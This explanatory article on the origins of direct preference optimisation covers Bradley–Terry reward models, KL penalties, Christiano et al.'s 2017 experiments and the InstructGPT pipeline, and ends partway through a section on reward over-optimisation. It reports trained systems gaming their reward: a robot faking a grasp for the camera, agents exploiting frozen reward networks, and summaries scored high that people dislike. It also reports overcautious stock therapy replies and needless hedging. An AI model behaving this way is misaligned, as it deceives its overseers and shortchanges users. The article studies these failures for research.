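# Direct preference optimisation: its origins in learned reward models, and bias in the approval logs used to train it

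## Comparisons, rewards and policies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, the response someone chose and the response they rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate model of what people like and then trains the language model to score well on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the core of RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long.

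### Policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the actions available in a given state. For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The policy, written π(y | x), assigns a probability to every possible response to that prompt.

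No model stores these probabilities one by one, because there are far too many responses. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. At 0.8 per token, a 200-token response has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, so researchers nearly always work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Because it has more tokens, a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

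The same product appears in older work on control. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* multiplies the probabilities of the actions along a simulated machine's path, but it also includes the probability of each new state given the previous state and action. For a single written response, that second probability is always 1, because the next state is just the old text plus the new token.

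### Why people compare instead of scoring

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. A video game supplies this number, but elsewhere someone has to make it up. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give the example of a simulated cancer treatment whose designers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The full reward function needed eight such scores and four thresholds, and the designers noticed that the results depended heavily on these values. Ordering the outcomes is much less contentious. In football, a corner kick is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, even if it is unclear what number each should get.

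Asking people to supply the scores creates a different problem, because they use scales differently. In the aesthetic ratings used in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's 3.65, on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Annotators who compared pairs agreed with one another more closely.

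The most direct test comes from Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, and randomly assigned workers to either score items numerically or compare them in pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparisons had an error rate of 6% against 18% for converted scores when workers judged the areas of circles, and 17% against 46% when they judged distances between cities. Comparing was faster and more accurate on all seven tasks, though the gap was only 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between workers. If people compared two items by scoring each and subtracting, the error rates should have been about equal, so people evidently compare in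 some other way.

A comparison gives a single bit of information, while a score out of 100 could give several, and Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough. Most of their tasks had a correct answer, unlike a choice between two essays. For behaviour without a correct answer, Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. They give this as their reason for using comparisons, but did not measure it in a separate experiment.

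### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons may be easier to make, but they are not necessarily reliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", not far from the 50% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but a statistician would expect this pattern, and it is why researchers usually treat a preference as a probability that rises with the difference in quality.

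The standard formula dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each response a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

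Inverting the formula gives the reward gap from the choice rate. If people choose A over B with probability p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the choice. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose A, so a trivial difference that every reader notices produces a larger gap than a serious one that half of them miss.

To fit the model, one looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, which for a single pair is

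−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the fitted reward for the chosen response is 1 higher than for the rejected response, the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected response's reward is 1 higher, the loss is 1.31. DPO uses this same loss but replaces r with a different expression.

The formula also constrains chains of comparisons. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the reward gaps add up, and the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they in fact tend to prefer C to A, no set of rewards fits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a fitting set of rewards exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

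### Only differences count

Rewards of 3 and 2 for two responses predict a 73% preference for the first, as do rewards of 103 and 102. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore determine the zero point of the rewards, so Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

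An answer with a reward of 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 3 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices give no information about whether a given poem is better than a given program.

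The missing constant does not matter when training a policy. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises the expected reward of every policy on that prompt by exactly 100, because the probabilities a policy assigns to the responses sum to one. The ranking of policies therefore does not change.

### KL divergence

A policy that chases reward with nothing to hold it back can end up far from where it started. RLHF as applied to language models, and DPO after it, therefore build in a charge for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

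KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all responses y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the new policy does the same, the divergence is 0. If it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.64. The divergence grows faster when the new policy moves towards a response that the reference policy makes rare. If the reference gives A 0.01 and B 0.99, a new policy that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 1.61. If the reference gives a response no probability at all, any move towards it makes the divergence infinite. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the 0.9 example changes the divergence from 0.37 to 0.51.

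Training then seeks the policy with the highest expected reward minus a penalty of β times the divergence. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and β is 1. Moving from even odds to a probability of 0.9 for A raises the expected reward by 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.37, a slight net gain. Moving from even odds to 0.99 raises the expected reward by 0.49 but incurs a penalty of 0.64, a net loss. If β is 0.1, the penalty for moving to 0.99 is only 0.06, so a small β allows large moves. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. They also prove that the constant from the previous section still makes no difference, as expected, since the penalty does not involve the reward.

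*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss also minimises the KL divergence between the recorded choice rates and the predicted ones, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. If people chose A 90% of the time and the fitted rewards predict 50%, that pair contributes the same 0.37 as above. If some set of rewards matches the recorded rates, and the model being fitted can express it, a perfect fit recovers those rates exactly. Otherwise, the fit comes as close to them as it can, and the pairs that people compared most often have the most influence on it.

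### Work before 2017

Learning from human ratings and rankings was a small but active field well before 2017. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system named TAMER, in which a person watched a program play and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. A linear formula was fitted to predict the key presses, and the program took whichever action had the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained it on Tetris and nineteen on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Wilson and colleagues instead used preferences between short runs, given by a simulated expert, on four control problems such as balancing a pole or a bicycle. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had a simulated expert rank each new behaviour against the best so far, and needed about 15 rankings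 to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. Fürnkranz and colleagues learned to rank actions on a pendulum, on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment. These problems were small because a few dozen answers were only enough to learn a simple description of what the person wanted, typically a weighted sum of features, and in several of the systems the researchers chose those features by hand. Nobody knew how to choose such features for raw video frames, let alone prose. Human time was also a limit. Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate in full.

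Unlike the rest, TAMER had trainers approve or disapprove of one behaviour at a time instead of comparing behaviours, a difference that matters for DPO. Knox and Stone already had doubts about what a key press meant. Their program learned nothing from silence, because a silent trainer might have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so that the same action earns approval early on but not later.

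Developers can now collect this kind of signal in bulk from approval logs, which record what people accepted or rejected while using a system, and turn it into preference pairs for DPO. The mathematics does not correct for approvals that reflect something other than preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual taste for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even where the same people would reverse some of their choices on reflection. A recorded approval is therefore not always a preference, although DPO treats it as one.

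## The learned reward model of Christiano and colleagues (2017)

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the simple reward formulas of earlier systems with a deep neural network and trained it alongside the policy. Their agent receives observations from its environment, such as the last four frames of an Atari game, and sends back actions, but the environment gives it no reward. It learns about the goal only through a person's comparisons of clips of its behaviour.

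### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network r̂ to the comparisons collected so far, and the first process then uses the updated network.

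The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that are robust to such changes. Their method does not yet include a KL penalty, and the policy starts from random behaviour.

The network gives a reward to each moment, but the person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, the method adds up the rewards within each clip and puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula:

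P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(sum of r̂ over clip 1 − sum of r̂ over clip 2).

An Atari clip has 25 steps. If each step of clip 1 has a reward 0.04 higher than the matching step of clip 2, the sums differ by 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 73%. One comparison cannot show which of the 25 steps made the clip better, but over thousands of comparisons, steps that appear often in preferred clips get higher rewards.

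The person can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". When they choose a clip, the loss is the usual −ln P(chosen clip preferred). For a tie, it is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. That average is lowest (0.69) when the two clips' summed rewards are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training on ties makes the rewards of similar clips more alike. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

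Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the predicted preference becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. They made this adjustment because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is, whereas the plain formula makes errors vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Suppose the fitted rewards favour one clip by 10 and the person picks the other. The loss is 10 under the plain formula but only 3 under the adjusted one, so a single slip has much less influence on the fit. The adjustment also changes the rewards themselves. If people choose A over B 90% of the time, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.2 and the adjusted one gives 2.8, because it treats some of the choices of B as random. Christiano and colleagues did not estimate the 10% from the answers. The adjustment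 also treats errors as equally likely in both directions, so it does not correct a mistake that most labellers share.

The method fits three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then rescales their outputs and averages them. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the system draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predictions differ most. For example, it would choose a pair for which the networks predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the person prefers clip 1 over a pair for which all three predict 50%, because the predictions for the second pair don't differ.

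The person makes comparisons most often at the start of training. On Atari, they first compare 500 pairs from an untrained policy, and the rate of comparisons then halves after 5 million frames. The reward network trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so comparisons of recent behaviour keep enough weight.

### The experiments

The researchers used tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent and used it to measure the results. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that an episode had ended, since an agent could infer from either how well it was doing. They compared training on labels from people, on synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

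Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours in total per task. On eight simulated robot tasks, the method needed only 700 labels to nearly match reinforcement learning from the true reward, and with 1,400 synthetic labels it did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

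Human labels on the robot tasks were usually somewhat less useful than synthetic ones, and at worst about half as efficient. They outperformed synthetic labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, where contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It eventually got near that level on Seaquest and Qbert, but never did on Space Invaders or Breakout. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and training on these often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling. On Qbert, the agent trained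 on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game in which random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn before it had overtaken a car.

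These comparisons between people and the program are fairly weak evidence, since every human result is a single run and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), used nine games, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and recordings of expert play. Human labels beat synthetic ones only on BeamRider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Labellers tried to guide the agent by favouring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

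The method's purpose is to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged success by watching the agents. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that a reward function the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

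People saw very little of what the agents did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or about half a percent. Christiano and colleagues give the share as under 1%, and as about 0.1% in the conference version of their paper. They estimate that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so cutting the number of labels further would not have saved much.

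The method can only train behaviour based on what the human judge can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, which are repeat experiments with one component changed or removed. They used synthetic labels throughout, 700 on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari.

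On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues also found no benefit and went back to random choice. On the robot tasks, comparing single moments instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a short clip. The team therefore picked the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length.

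Another ablation trained the network on scores instead of comparisons. The program reported each clip's exact total reward, and the network learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

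In the most important ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, on clips from the untrained policy, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned not to lose points but never learned to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) adds that once feedback stops, the network has to predict rewards for situations nobody has judged. Some predictions are too high, and training a policy to maximise predicted reward leads it into those situations. When labelling continues, a person soon sees the odd behaviour and prefers something else. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training. This finding is relevant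 to DPO, which in its basic form trains on a fixed set of comparisons, although a result from Pong may not hold for language models.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

A policy that behaves well does not prove that the reward network is right, because the network may be accurate only for the behaviour that the policy went through while people were correcting it. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward networks from successful runs and training new agents on them. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than the originals, although their reward network was fully trained from the beginning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents keep exploiting the reward network in this way only when it was frozen.

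McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they kept the number of synthetic comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling. More practice improved the original agent but worsened the performance of new agents trained on its frozen reward. After long practice, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. The researchers hypothesise that the network then learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but learns little about how to score the flailing with which every new agent starts.

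They saw the problem more clearly in a small grid world, where the agent earns reward by staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave spuriously high rewards there. Many new agents pursued those rewards and ended with a true reward near zero. Averaging five networks lowered the spurious rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The ensemble is therefore useful for more than choosing questions. However, both environments are very simple, and in another grid world longer practice did not cause this harm.

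The failure may not matter to someone who only wants the trained policy, but it matters to anyone who keeps a reward network to train a later or more capable model. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward only works for the policy trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy and not a reward function.

### Do people judge clips by summed reward?

The method assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is wrong. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it, and another shows a car swerving out of a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, so the first clip has the higher total, yet most people would prefer the second.

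They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V*(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation s. If actions have certain effects, then

regret = V*(start of clip) − (summed reward in the clip + V*(end of clip)).

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a delivery van is ten steps from its destination, so that V* is −10. Two steps towards the destination have a total reward of −2 and leave eight to go, for a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps away also have a total reward of −2 but leave twelve to go, for a regret of 4. Because the summed rewards are equal, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 50% preference. With regret in place of reward, it predicts a 98% preference for the steps towards the destination.

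To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of such a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret did better, but neither predicted individual choices well. They typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. In training, the main benefit of regret was that it needed fewer preferences. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, while with 18 to 90, regret succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

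Christiano and colleagues told their contractors in 2017 to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This amounts to asking which clip has the higher summed reward. Wording of this kind seems to have some effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?". Answers then matched summed reward slightly more closely, but each group had only nine people. The contractors probably still gave some weight to what was likely to happen after a clip ended.

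Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, see evidence of this in the 2017 robot results, where the learned rewards anticipated later success. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Christiano and colleagues observed the anticipation with synthetic labels, which a program produced by counting only the reward inside each clip. Fitting a reward model to such labels can produce anticipation by itself, since the moments just before a success often fall in the same clip as the success.

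Marklund and Van Roy also object that regret assumes the judge understands the environment. A person might want a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, near the treasure. They would then prefer clips in which the robot goes left. A system designed on the assumption that the person knows the left edge is a dead end would infer that something on the left is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the judge's own estimate of future reward to the summed reward and learn the two separately, so a mistaken belief ends up in the estimate and not in the goal. They prove that this recovers the right goal if the judge's choices are consistent with their beliefs, even when the beliefs are false. Which model to use remains an open question. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another, between summed reward and regret, while *Repairing Reward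 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to simulate human labels.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method works so well even if people judge by regret. The loss fits whatever per-step number best explains people's choices, whether or not that number is a reward. If people judge by regret, that number is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best available action and, for any other action, minus the amount of future reward it gives up.

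Using the advantage as a reward does surprisingly little harm. The highest total an agent can get is 0, and it gets this only by taking the best action every time, so the best policies don't change. Learning is also faster, because every mistake lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later. With an exact advantage, reinforcement learning would be unnecessary, since the agent could take the action with the highest advantage at each step.

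The trouble comes from errors in the fit. The constant that cannot be determined from comparisons is now added to the reward at every step. This is harmless when every episode has the same length, but not when the agent can decide when to finish. If errors make the rewards around some repeatable loop of actions add up to more than 0, the agent gets the most reward by repeating the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing reinforcement learning on the fitted advantage with simply taking the highest-valued action. The two methods performed differently in 75 simulations, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. Christiano and colleagues had made all their episodes continuous to avoid giving the agent clues, which also protected them from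 this problem.

The two accounts predict the same choices when a language model answers a single prompt and the exchange ends there. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(start) cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, and V*(end) is 0 for both, which leaves only the difference in reward. In a longer conversation the accounts differ, because a person judging by regret also considers how well the conversation can go after the response. Knox and colleagues point out that, even in such conversations, developers of chat models trained each response as if nothing came after it. This ignores later consequences if the fitted score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes them.

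## Reward models applied to language

The 2017 method needed only a few changes to work on text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). An episode became one response y to one prompt x, with a reward only at the end. People compared whole responses instead of clips, so the reward model gave each response a single score r(x, y) instead of summing scores for separate moments. The policy started from a model that already wrote fluent English, rather than from random behaviour. The reward model started from the same language model because its scores had to reflect the meaning of the text.

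Reading a prompt takes effort, so labellers picked the best of four responses to each one. The predicted probability that they pick response yᵢ to prompt x is exp(r(x, yᵢ)), where r is the reward, divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all four responses. This is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two responses. If one of four responses has a reward 1 higher than each of the others, labellers have a 48% chance of picking it. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred these continuations to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively.

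### The objective

The other change was to add the KL penalty. Written in full, the quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. In practice, each response earns the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

and averaging the last term over the policy's responses gives β times the KL divergence. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as probable as the reference policy does, the logarithm is 6.9. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, this costs 0.69.

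The penalty has two parts. The first, −β ln π(y | x), rewards the policy for varied responses. The second, β ln π_ref(y | x), penalises text that the starting model would rarely write and the reward model cannot score reliably. Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of removing one or both parts, using a program that scored how positive a text was. With neither part, the policy answered different prompts with the same gibberish ("sound flowed instantly easily easily easily"). With only the first, it produced more varied gibberish. The program rated both as 99.97% positive.

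The penalty keeps text fluent, but it doesn't ensure that the reward is right. A coding error once reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text in coherent English.

To train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues added a third term to the objective (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The term rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary text from its original training. Without it, the model got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β instead lowered the reward and did not fully reverse the decline. DPO keeps only the first two terms, which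 together have an exact solution.

### Three stages and four networks

InstructGPT's training became the standard pipeline for RLHF:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers write good responses to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is both the reference policy and the starting point for the policy.
2. **Reward modelling.** Labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine gives 36 preference pairs. The reward model is a copy of a fine-tuned model whose last layer outputs one number instead of token probabilities, and it trains on the Bradley–Terry loss.
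3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy responds to 31,000 prompts that need no human labels. The reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy.

The third stage needs reinforcement learning because the policy picks each token at random from its probabilities, and ordinary training cannot trace the score back through those picks. PPO instead samples responses and reinforces the good ones. Each response gets a single score, so PPO also has to estimate how much each of perhaps 200 tokens contributed to it. For this it uses a value network, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable when the response turns out better than predicted, and less probable when it turns out worse. It also limits how far each update can move the policy from where it was just before, while the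 KL penalty discourages drift from the fixed reference policy.

The third stage therefore uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found it best to keep the value network entirely separate from the policy, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. Their largest networks had 6.7 billion parameters each, so the four together had about 27 billion. DPO doesn't use a reward model or a value network, and in its basic form the policy generates no text during training.

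Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, it took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but still under 2% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The extra computing therefore mattered most to groups that started from someone else's model.

Getting the training to work was arguably the bigger problem. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at very different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted β continuously to hit a target distance. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all their policies, partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic stopped some runs early when training became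 unstable (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

### What the labellers rewarded

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers liked its summaries slightly less than those of a program that returned the first three sentences of the source.

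One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When they checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences even to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues think many labellers checked mainly for copying, because that is a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned what labellers chose, and a more accurate reward model would have made the copying worse.

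The later projects put more work into the labels. Stiennon and colleagues collected them in batches, trained their labellers carefully and monitored their answers. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these labels to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap in preference between the two kinds of training. The reward model also overvalued length. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

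InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, labelled the data. They preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. The original GPT-3 had learned to continue web text, not to follow instructions, so the smaller model may have been preferred without knowing more. People who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so it had not merely learned the quirks of its own labellers.

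InstructGPT's answers still reflected its labellers' habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so the data usually did not show where labellers would have disagreed.

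Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations the crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treated as rejected. Early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The data had examples of what to avoid but few of a good reply to a difficult message, and a stock reply was enough for a high harmlessness score. The crowdworkers were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

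### Over-optimisation

Language models can exploit the errors of a frozen reward model, as the Atari agents did. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with a range of β values and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them far less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored highest were ones people tended to like less.

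*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. As this training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, peaked and fell.

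Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

gold score = d × (a − c × ln d),

where a and c are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and is back to zero at 55. Whatever the constants, the formula implies that all the gain is gone at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

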